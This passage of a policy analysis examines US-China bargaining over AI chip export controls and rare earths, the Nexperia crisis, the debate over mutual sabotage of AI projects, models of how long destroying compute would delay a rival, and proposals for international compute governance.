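The evidence about Nvidia's H20 chip is good but less consistent. When Washington let sales resume in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". A month earlier, however, he had told Congress that the London deal was not a "quid pro quo" and had cited the restriction as proof that the administration was getting tougher.

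If Bessent's July account is right, Washington may have restricted the H20 partly to have a concession to offer, and China's pressure over rare earths did less to win that concession than it seemed to. But officials have a reason to describe a forced concession as planned. Lutnick also gave a commercial motive, saying that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Fortune's conclusion that Chinese pressure "likely played a role" is a fair reading of the officials' own statements.

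### The October escalation and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of the companies on it, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths, meant to apply worldwide. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It would also end its antitrust and anti-dumping investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year.

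This is the clearest case of China getting an American chip control suspended. The American and Chinese suspensions appear in the same published deal, a month after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule. When the truce was about to expire a year later, the two governments extended both suspensions to the same day, 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the American extension, but the matching dates leave little doubt that the two extensions were linked.

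The link to the H200 is much weaker. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China less than six weeks after Busan, so the timing fits, but the truce's published terms don't mention the chip. In November, just after the truce began, the White House had refused to allow sales of the stronger B30A. After Trump approved the H200, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it, which would be odd if it had fought for the concession. Nvidia's lobbying and the fee that Trump demanded could explain the decision without any Chinese pressure.

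### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also hurt an American ally. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for airbags, lighting and other car parts. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) reports that by the end of September the Dutch government had used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations, and that in early October it suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government denied acting under American pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed the chief executive.

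China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories and telling the staff there to ignore orders from the Netherlands. The Dutch government had taken over Nexperia's headquarters but couldn't get most of its chips, because more than 70 per cent of them pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Within weeks, Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories would have to close. Carmakers couldn't easily switch to other chips, because substitutes would need to be certified to the strict reliability standards for car parts.

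China began to ease the ban on 1 November, after the Busan deal, but carmakers didn't find a way round the shortage until January 2026. The Dutch government eventually gave up control of Nexperia as a gesture of goodwill.

The Netherlands had some warning of the American rule but no say in it, and China's response hit European factories. Trump and Xi then settled the matter between themselves. Washington used its influence to get the chips moving again, so the alliance was of some use to the Dutch. But a government that remembers this will expect that the next American control could close factories in its own country, and that they may stay closed until Washington and Beijing make a deal.

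Tan adds a second grievance. ASML gave up selling its EUV machines to China at a high cost, and then Washington agreed to sell China H200s, which TSMC can't make without those machines. The two grievances help explain why European governments have discussed retaliating against the MATCH Act instead of welcoming it.

Tan proposes that the allies promise a joint response. If China had known that cutting off Nexperia's chips would lead several countries at once to stop selling it machine tools, chemicals and aircraft parts, it might have held back. The United States and the European Union each buy 15 to 16 per cent of China's exports, which gives them considerable leverage. But the promise would require Japan to stop selling machine tools to its largest trading partner because Volvo was short of chips, and Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that it would.

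### Comparing the two chokepoints

Rare earths and AI chips give their owners different kinds of leverage.

| | China's rare earths | America's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Factories abroad began to close within about two months | China's existing chips keep working, so the loss builds up over years |
| Substitutes | Other countries have ores and know how to refine them, but need years to build plants | China makes its own chips, but too few, and gets others by smuggling and renting |
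| Durability | Weakens as new refineries open | Lasts while American chips keep improving and allies withhold machines |
| Damage to the user | Lost sales, and possibly shortages at home | Lost sales for Nvidia and the toolmakers, which leaves them less for research |

In *The Burn and the Choke*, an article on the website War on the Rocks, Camba (2026) argues that the American chokepoint will outlast the Chinese one. Western companies developed refining technology decades ago and largely abandoned it because Chinese imports were cheap. When China restricts supply, prices rise, and governments pay for mines and refineries that nobody would have built otherwise. Rare earth prices rose sharply, perhaps tenfold, after a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, and Japan found other suppliers and invested in new capacity. Camba lists projects in Australia, Canada, Norway and Japan that could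 greatly reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer, because they are hard to separate and China processes nearly all of them.

A Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia, by contrast, has to catch up with chips that keep improving. Camba also considers chip controls more precise, since BIS can set a performance limit and allow everything below it, while a rare earth ban hurts China's own manufacturers. As evidence he cites a 40 per cent rise in the Chinese price of one magnet material in August 2025, which he attributes to hoarding. This part of the argument is doubtful for a long ban, because producers who can't export the material have to sell it in China, which should eventually push the domestic price down.

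Camba also applies one of his principles unevenly. He says that every use of a chokepoint encourages the victim to replace it, and counts this against China. But American controls have the same weakness, since they gave Huawei customers and Beijing a reason to keep Nvidia out. His remaining argument is that a refinery is easier to copy than TSMC and ASML. That is probably true, though it depends on allies continuing to withhold machines, and the Nexperia episode gave them a reason to hesitate.

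Even if the American chokepoint lasts longer, it doesn't follow that the United States will win a negotiation. Camba himself concedes that China's threat secured the pause in the Affiliates Rule. A simple example with invented figures shows how the weaker long-term position can prevail. Suppose that a rare earth cut-off costs the United States $10 billion a month until new refineries open two years later. A chip embargo costs China $1 billion in the first month, $2 billion in the second, and so on. After n months the losses in billions of dollars are

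United States: 10n  China: n(n + 1) ÷ 2

After six months the United States has lost $60 billion and China $21 billion. Their losses are equal after 19 months, and after two years China has lost $300 billion and the United States $240 billion. After that, only China's losses grow. The United States would have the better position if its president could ignore the first year and a half, but closed car factories and an approaching election might lead the president to settle in month three.

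Stockpiles weaken the threat of retaliation, because a buyer with enough material can wait. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for electric and hybrid cars, according to Camba, while the American government's stockpile would keep only some arms production going for several months. If every American manufacturer held about a year's supply, China would lose much of its advantage in speed.

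Farrell and Newman wrote about weaponized interdependence in 2019, when the United States was by far its main user. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 essay, treats the June 2025 deal with China as the start of a new period, in which the United States has to defend itself against the kind of pressure it had applied to others for more than two decades. China meets both conditions in their 2019 framework because the refineries are on its territory and it has spent years building a licensing system that lets officials decide who gets the output. In 2025, delays by a few of those officials helped stop production lines in another country.

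Chinese law may also be starting to put pressure on the foreign companies that American export controls depend on. On 30 November 2026, American agencies warned that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that obey the controls and stop some of their managers from leaving the country, Sky News Arabia reported. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the regulations don't target any country. If China enforces them this way, companies with factories in China, such as Samsung, will have to consider the risk of punishment by Beijing as well as Washington when they decide whether to comply.

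### The truce after Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the truce had already been extended to 10 January. They agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations but didn't announce a further extension. China's summary of the meeting didn't mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

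Trump had put off some tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Asked that week about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." But BIS released its rule restricting remote access to advanced chips the same day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

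A week later, however, China extended its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban to 27 January. China also has reasons for restraint. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks that new rare earth controls would destroy the truce and that China badly needs to prevent further American controls. Beijing may also be waiting to see how the new rule works in practice. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it, because Trump has helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia.

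On 30 November China announced export controls on some advanced robots, to take effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The ministry cited national security, and an American analyst saw them as part of a longer effort to control technologies in which China leads. The controls could also be the promised countermeasure to the chip rule, but the timing fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't establish that the rule was the cause.

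China hasn't given up its leverage during the truce. The White House said in 2025 that general licences would amount to removing China's mineral controls, but a year later exporters still needed licences, the ban on sales to the American military remained, and rare earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), from a German investor site, reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets between January and August 2026, but only 9.6 per cent, or about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States. If the figures are right, China can keep the United States short while selling more to everyone else, which is much closer to selective denial than Camba's argument allows. American arms manufacturers have to stop using Chinese magnets from January 2027, however, so some of the fall in shipments may be America's own choice.

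Short truce extensions suit a government that wants to maintain its threat of retaliation. Because the truce expires every couple of months, American officials have to ask before each new chip control whether it will jeopardize the next extension. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, while Washington was planning a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The MATCH Act could be a harder test. An analyst quoted by CNA calls its limits on chipmaking equipment "a pretty big red line" for China. If Congress passes a control that the president can't waive, he can't trade it for minerals, so China would gain less by threatening him afterwards and have more reason to threaten before the vote.

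### Unwilling or unable?

If capability means what a government could do regardless of the consequences, the United States held back in 2025 because it was not willing to go further. BIS could have kept the H20 restriction and the Affiliates Rule in force. It had already written both, and China could not repeal them.

The United States could deny China chips in June 2025, but more determination would not have produced the magnets it needed to withstand China's response. That required stockpiles and refineries, which take years to build. Within a single year, not having them limits policy almost as much as a lack of legal authority would, but over a decade it is largely a choice. American officials had long known how much the country depended on Chinese refining, and they did not reduce that dependence because the imports were cheap.

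## Could a country cut off a rival's chips by sabotage or force?

A country that has no chips, machines or minerals to withhold can still attack the places where its rival makes or uses chips. Iran, which makes none of the essential inputs, damaged three American-owned data centres in March 2026. Cutting a rival off altogether is much harder, because a large country can replace much of what it loses. In one quantitative model, even a very extensive attack causes a delay of only roughly one to five years. The attacker would also have to accept a serious risk of war. The option of using force therefore makes it more plausible that any sufficiently motivated country could undermine a rival's chip supply, but only if "sufficiently motivated" includes being willing to accept the losses of a war.

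### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's chief executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

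In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney divide the argument into four steps. First, superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, would give the first country to build it an advantage that even nuclear-armed rivals couldn't resist. Second, China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it that way. Third, the United States would rather limit its own AI development than fight China. Fourth, both countries would therefore settle for slower progress. In a separate paper, Delaney qualifies the second step, saying that China would attack only if it expected to lose nearly all its power once the United States alone had superintelligence.

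The possible measures range from espionage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, their suppliers and their supporting infrastructure, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. Hendrycks and his co-authors order them from small, secret attacks to large, open ones, so that a rival has a chance to back down early. Many of these measures would leave the rival's chips intact. For example, an insider who tampers with a model delays its developer, who can still retrain it on the same chips.

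The three authors think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them, or at least those that train or run military AI, to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It adds that a hostile government could use propaganda to stir up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need. Almost any government could try this, but it would slow new construction without stopping existing chips.

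*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expresses more doubt that sabotage is easy. Its main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites, in different machines run by different companies, and an operator who notices an attack can switch the power off. In the tabletop exercises the paper describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides' progress but did not stop it. There were few games, however, and real governments might behave differently.

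### How long would destroying chips delay a rival?

The LessWrong estimate of a handful of years comes from a model of the effects of destroying a country's compute. Its author, who thanks Delaney for mentorship, first forecasts the world's total compute. In the model, China has about 14 per cent of that total, falling to 9 per cent by the time of an attack because the model assumes the United States will have partly closed China's routes to foreign chips. The author also forecasts how much faster researchers find better algorithms when they have more compute.

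The model then sets a milestone: the amount of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, that a country needs to train a superintelligent AI. An attack removes some of the country's computing power, and the delay is the extra time the country needs to reach the milestone.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres only | 50 to 90 per cent of the rival's current compute | Very little delay |
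| Chip production only | The few factories that make and package the most advanced chips | Nearly ten times the delay at its peak, but much less once the rival has installed most of the chips it needs |
| Both at once | Current compute and chip production | Not much more delay at its peak, but later attacks still work |
| Both, then repeated attacks | 90 per cent of current compute, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | Much more delay |

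No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. The paper concludes that destroying compute can delay a determined rival but not stop it permanently.

A rough calculation shows why attacks on data centres achieve so little. Suppose that a country's compute grows two and a half times a year, in line with worldwide sales of AI chips, and that its suppliers keep delivering on schedule after the attack. Then

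years to regain the old total = log(1 + share destroyed) ÷ log(2.5)

A country that loses 90 per cent of its chips regains its previous level of compute in about eight months. After one year it has 64 per cent of the compute it would have had without the loss, and after two years it has 86 per cent. The share rises because the number of missing chips stays the same while the total keeps growing.

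Stopping production has a more lasting effect. If factories close for two years and then resume at their old rate, the country stays two years behind its previous path as long as growth continues at the same pace. But its existing chips keep working, so closing the factories won't stop a country that already has enough chips to reach its goal. Stopping production is therefore most effective early on, when a government has the least evidence that its rival is close to superintelligence and the least reason to start a war over it.

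The rival can also pool its surviving chips. The model assumes that the government would give the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute and that the company would use all of it for research. Suppose the company previously had a fifth of the country's compute and used 37 per cent of that to serve customers, leaving 12.6 per cent of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed 80 per cent of the country's chips, the company would have 18 per cent of the original total for research, more than it had before.

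In the model, pooling compute nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, the leading company can end up ahead of schedule. This may overstate how well pooling works as a defence, because a government worried enough about a rival might pool its compute before anyone attacked. Pooling would also take chips from other companies, universities and public services, and the model doesn't count the economic effects.

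Some of the model's other assumptions could make its estimate of the delay too short. Investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb, but the model assumes that the government would make up any shortfall and keep construction on schedule. It also assumes that AI will greatly speed up its own development. If it doesn't, better algorithms will make up for lost chips more slowly. The model covers only attacks on compute and its production.

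However, the results assume that the attacker destroys the stated share, which the author expects to require hitting several dozen sites in the rival's territory and supply chain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that threats of sabotage would slow AI progress but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on large clusters in particular places.

An attacker may also harm its own chip supply. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, about two-thirds of China's compute came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented, most of them made by TSMC. If China destroyed the factories that supply Nvidia, it would lose its own supply of Nvidia chips. The LessWrong post calls a Chinese first strike on American AI almost infeasible, both for this reason and because China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with armed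 forces less able to operate far from home. The United States would lose fewer chips by attacking Chinese factories, but China could still retaliate.

### Does the will to strike follow from the ability?

The LessWrong author argues that a government's willingness to attack depends on its capability. If it could set its rival back by years with a few strikes, it could choose a limited attack and offer to negotiate. An attack on dozens of sites would be less plausible, because it would be harder to carry out and to present as limited. If only a land invasion would work, the author thinks politicians would never approve it.

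*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for a nuclear first strike that supports part of this argument:

smallest gain worth a strike = (cost of the attack + (1 − chance of success) × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If a government would lose 1 unit by attacking and another 100 to retaliation if the attack failed, then with a 90 per cent chance of success it should attack for any gain above about 12 units. With a 50 per cent chance, the gain would have to exceed 102. A government that can attack more reliably should therefore be more willing to do so.

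But the formula assumes that a successful strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. A strike on data centres would leave the enemy's missiles intact, so the attacker has to expect retaliation even if the strike succeeds:

smallest gain worth a strike = (cost of the attack + chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If the chance of retaliation is 50%, even a strike that is certain to succeed would have to gain more than 51. Better weapons can't lower the threshold below that unless they also reduce the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

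A government might also not know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear launch is easy to recognise, whereas AI improves gradually and no single advance clearly calls for an attack. Developers could hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. Foreign officials who knew about a project might still misjudge what it could do. MIRI adds that even developers often can't predict a new model's abilities, and that they can extend those abilities considerably after training.

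Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Hendrycks has suggested a clearer threshold, which is the use of thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help. He expects this stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to notice it and interfere. MIRI doubts that a rival can count on having so much time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, calculates the time left to answer a violation as

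response window = catch-up time − time needed to act

If catching up takes 12 months and a response takes five, a government has seven months to begin its response. If more compute cuts the catch-up time to six months, the government has only one month, which it could easily miss by waiting for certainty.

One reader defended MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, arguing that the size of the gap between countries matters more than any particular advance, and that neither side has much reason to attack while the gap stays small. This is sensible, but it means that few governments will be willing to attack in ordinary circumstances, even if they can.

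*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a country that loses the race to human-level AI would have no credible way to strike back, so waiting wouldn't keep it safe as it did in the Cold War. Leaders who believed this might still accept a very high risk of retaliation. In 2025, MIRI asked why governments weren't already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, beyond imposing export controls. One plausible answer is that none of them was confident enough in the danger from AI to risk a war.

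Potential victims can also make an attack less attractive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to announce that it will respond to attacks on its AI infrastructure, for example with economic sanctions, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. Companies can also protect their data centres better against hackers. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if sabotage stopped working, a government that wanted to halt a rival could threaten it only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

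### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

The clearest case so far of a government attacking a rival's compute came during the war that began with joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Amazon confirmed that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) places two of the sites in the United Arab Emirates and the third in Bahrain. The newsletter Memorandum cites several news outlets that described this as the first time a state had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

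Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site supported military and intelligence operations. The American armed forces did use commercial AI in the war. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that they built systems such as Anthropic's Claude into their intelligence platforms, and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That doesn't establish that the Bahrain site was involved. But Defense.info considers mixing military and commercial work in one data centre a legal liability. An enemy can then argue that the building is a legitimate target, which may make the enemy more willing to attack.

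The strikes show that a country that doesn't control a chokepoint can still damage a rival's compute. Hammond-Errey argues in *When war reaches cloud AI becomes target* that concentrating digital infrastructure in a few places makes it easier for enemies to find and hit. But the strikes don't show that Iran could have made much difference to the American supply of AI chips. The damaged sites were commercial cloud facilities, most American compute is far beyond the range of Iranian drones, and the factories that make the chips kept working.

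The strikes are also weak evidence of what governments would do in peacetime. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran had much less to fear from retaliation than a country at peace would. The LessWrong author suggests that a nuclear power with no AI industry of its own might threaten American and Chinese data centres to gain a say in how AI develops. Such a country would have fewer chips to lose, but both the United States and China could retaliate.

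### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A blockade or war that stopped production in Taiwan would disrupt both American and Chinese companies, because both rely on chips from TSMC. China might start such a conflict for reasons unrelated to AI. MIRI explains that the United States tries to deter an invasion by leaving open whether it would intervene and by threatening severe economic consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

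The length of the cutoff would depend on whether the factories survived. After a blockade, they could restart once fuel, chemicals and spare parts arrived again, though their owners might have to discard unfinished chips. If a war destroyed the factories, the owners would need years to build replacements and would have to wait for new lithography machines from ASML. The LessWrong post estimates that losing the world's leading chip and packaging factories would probably eliminate more than 90 per cent of new compute for years.

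The United States would lose far more chips than China, but it would probably keep its lead. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count gave the large American cloud companies about 16 million H100-equivalents and China 2.8 million. The American total would normally grow two and a half times a year, reaching 100 million in two years. If nobody received any foreign chips for those two years, and Huawei made 400,000 H100-equivalents a year (the Institute for Progress's highest estimate for 2026), China would have 3.6 million and the American companies would still have 16 million. The American advantage would shrink from almost six to one to about four and a half to one.

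In a war, however, the United States would probably also stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. That would leave China with about 2.6 million H100-equivalents after the same two years, less than it started with. The total could be higher if Huawei's output kept growing, or lower if its factories could no longer get foreign memory and spare parts. China would gain more if it cared mainly about stopping American growth and was willing to give up most of its own.

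Factories outside Taiwan would reduce the loss. At the growth rate used above, the world's compute would normally rise by 150 per cent in a year. If Taiwan stopped production and factories elsewhere could make a fifth of current output, compute would rise by 18 per cent. If they could make half, it would rise by 46 per cent. The new American plants of TSMC, Samsung and Intel could therefore make a large difference, but only if memory and packaging were also available outside Taiwan.

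After an attack, the American government could also pool its chips, as the LessWrong author expects. A Chinese blockade meant to slow American AI could then leave the leading American company with more compute for research than before.

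## What does this mean for governing AI through its chips?

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who has how much compute. An embargo is a weak basis for it. Withholding chips can delay a rival and may persuade it to negotiate, but only while the supplier is willing to withhold them and the rival can't make enough of its own. Rules against dangerous AI would have to last much longer than any American chip policy has since 2022.

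### Why chips seemed governable

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments could control compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people. Officials can detect large groups of chips, count them and keep them from particular users, and only a few companies make the chips. Some of these properties depend much more than others on one government's choices.

A foreign government can find most large AI data centres by satellite, whether or not their owners cooperate, because they use so much power and there are few of them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and by one estimate the world had only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Some may still be hidden underground or inside other industrial sites. The government also can't see from outside what the computers are doing, so it needs the owner's records or access to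 the building to find out.

Counting chips also requires keeping records from the time the chips leave the factory. Nobody kept such records for the chips now in China, which is one reason estimates of smuggled compute are so uncertain.

The small number of suppliers results from decades of investment, and no government could change it quickly. But an embargo gives the target a reason to build its own industry, which can add suppliers over time.

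The power to withhold chips depends most on one government's choices, and the government largely loses it once the chips are sold.

Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets chips, and enforce safety rules. An embargo only influences who gets chips. It can make the other two goals harder, because a country that can't buy American chips has little reason to tell the US government what it does with its own chips.

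### Three ways to organise control

One government can run an embargo alone, the supplier countries can run one together, or they can make an agreement that includes the rival.

| Arrangement | Capability it needs | Willingness it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One country's embargo | Legal power over nearly all foreign chipmakers, and enough inspectors to catch smugglers | To accept lost sales, quarrels with allies and retaliation for as long as the embargo lasts |
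| Suppliers' coalition | Laws in each member country that cover its own chips, machines, parts and servicing | To accept similar losses in every member country, including those that fear the rival less |
| Agreement that includes the rival | Reliable ways to check each other's data centres and chip factories | To limit one's own AI development and admit foreign inspectors |

A supplier that leaves an embargo weakens it more if it sells finished chips than if it sells inputs for making them, because a rival needs only one willing seller to get finished chips. To make its own chips, the rival needs every essential input, so a single supplier that still refuses to sell can stop it.

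Suppose that five countries each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their controls for five years, and that they decide independently. If any of them could sell the rival all the finished chips it wants, the chance that none does is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

If each of them instead controls a different input that the rival can't replace, the chance that at least one keeps withholding it is

1 − 0.1⁵ ≈ 99.999 per cent

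A coalition that withholds the means of making chips can therefore survive a member leaving much better than one that withholds only finished chips. But 99.999 per cent is far too optimistic, because governments respond to each other's decisions. If the United States dropped its controls, the Netherlands and Japan would have little reason to keep theirs. The rival would also be working on replacements for all five inputs.

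An agreement that includes the rival has a different weakness. A supplier that left the agreement could sell unrecorded chips to either side, and each side would suspect the other of buying them.

A country can quickly undo its own embargo by changing policy, as the United States did for the H20 chip in 2025. A coalition's embargo can survive a similar change in one member country, but probably not in the United States, whose companies design most of the finished chips. An agreement with the rival gives each side some reason to stay in it, because leaving would free the other side too. That reason lasts only while both sides prefer restraint to a race, and a new leader might not.

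If China could make all the chips it wanted, neither an American embargo nor a coalition would hold it back. An agreement could still cover those chips if China let inspectors into its factories. But China would gain less by signing, since it would no longer need the foreign chips the other parties could offer.

An embargo can also help make an agreement possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that export controls leave fewer governments with large amounts of compute, so fewer have to take part. It adds that the United States might need no agreement at all, at least for a while, if strict chip controls and very good security around its trained models kept everyone else from reaching the frontier. American law alone could then govern the most advanced AI. Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so the United States isn't in that position.

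### Belfield's non-proliferation regime

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supplier countries could turn their export controls into something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of his proposed Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. A state that failed could try again later and buy the chips once it met the standards. The rules would cover only the best data-centre chips, which he and his co-authors estimate at less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

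Belfield expects the supplier countries to sustain this regime out of self-interest. They value their alliances with the United States and share some of its worries about China. Once they regulate their own AI companies, they won't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracts developers by having no rules. Countries that buy chips would join to keep their access. Stockpiling wouldn't protect them for long, because developers need each new generation of chips to stay at the frontier.

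The argument about stockpiling has held up well. Chinese companies bought large numbers of A800s and H800s before the United States restricted them in 2023, but they still went abroad to rent newer Blackwell chips.

Other parts of Belfield's September 2024 case look weaker now. He cited assessments that diversion was relatively small, but the Institute for Progress attributes about a fifth of China's compute in 2026 to smuggling. He also expected bipartisan American support to keep the controls in place for the foreseeable future, but fifteen months later Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200. European opposition to the MATCH Act also suggests that allies can share a concern about China and still refuse to let Washington decide how they respond.

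China would probably stay outside Belfield's agency at first. He argues that his agreement would treat China better than the present controls do, because China could regain access to chips by proving that it met the standards. But China's rivals would set those standards. Belfield concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the agreement, and that it might seem as unfair as the NPT, which lets some states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to others.

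### A worldwide pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt large training runs anywhere in the world. Governments would agree on a compute ceiling, perhaps 10²⁵ operations at first. Chips would enforce it by counting their own operations or by not working without a valid licence. Public registers would track each chip from the factory to its user, and governments would limit production and exports.

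Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the hardware, the tracking and the law to the legs of a tripod, because the system would probably collapse if any one of them were missing. If regulators set a ceiling but can't trace chips, a developer can train a model in secret. Regulators who can trace chips also need legal power over the owner, or they can't intervene.

The proposal usefully sets out what governments would need for a pause if they were willing to attempt one, but American chip policy has most often lacked willingness. A pause would also hurt the United States more than an embargo does, because it would stop American AI companies from using much of their lead in compute, whereas an embargo takes customers from Nvidia.

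### How much leakage each goal can tolerate

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends combining limits on the compute used for training, restrictions on how people can use finished models, and identity checks on cloud customers. Getting round all of these would be much harder than getting round one.

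If three layers each stop 60 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 6.4 per cent (0.4³) of attempts get through. But a Chinese company that trains its own model on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre avoids all three layers. Layers are therefore most useful against customers who depend on American companies, and add little against a rival with its own supply.

Export controls also depend on separate checks of how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the controls rest on the assumption that buyers can't replace restricted chips by combining many weaker ones.

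These gaps matter less for an embargo than for a safety regime. An embargo that leaks a fifth of the chips still slows a rival by denying it the rest, but a single secret training run could defeat a ban on dangerous training. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought China about 22 times the compute needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. The smuggled chips are scattered among many owners and would be hard to use all together, but a regime that lost track of so many couldn't credibly promise that no such run was taking place.

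### The problem of commitment

A government that can impose and lift controls as it likes has more to bargain with, but everyone else has to plan for a possible reversal. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that gives up Chinese customers this year may find next year that Washington has traded away its own controls for minerals. Chatham House thinks American inconsistency has made even short-term decisions very uncertain for companies and governments in the supply chain.

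The target has to plan too. It should build its own chip industry if

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra cost of making its own chips

If a cut-off would cost China $100 billion, and making its own chips would cost $30 billion more than buying them, then building the industry is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above 30 per cent. Letting Nvidia sell the H200 would discourage China from building only if it lowered China's estimate of that chance to below 30 per cent, and a licence that a later official can revoke may not be enough. The United States could end up with the drawbacks of both selling chips and withholding them, because China could buy American chips today and still spend heavily to replace them.

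A lasting regime requires suppliers to promise that they will deny chips to states that break the rules and keep supplying states that follow them. A permanent embargo doesn't reward states for following the rules. A government that trades access to chips for minerals makes both promises hard to believe, since access then depends on something other than the rules.

Events in June 2026 gave even allies a reason to doubt that the United States would keep supplying them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced AI models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Two weeks later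 officials exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July foreign users regained access to the more widely used model. The order concerned models, but it was based on the same export control law as the chip rules.

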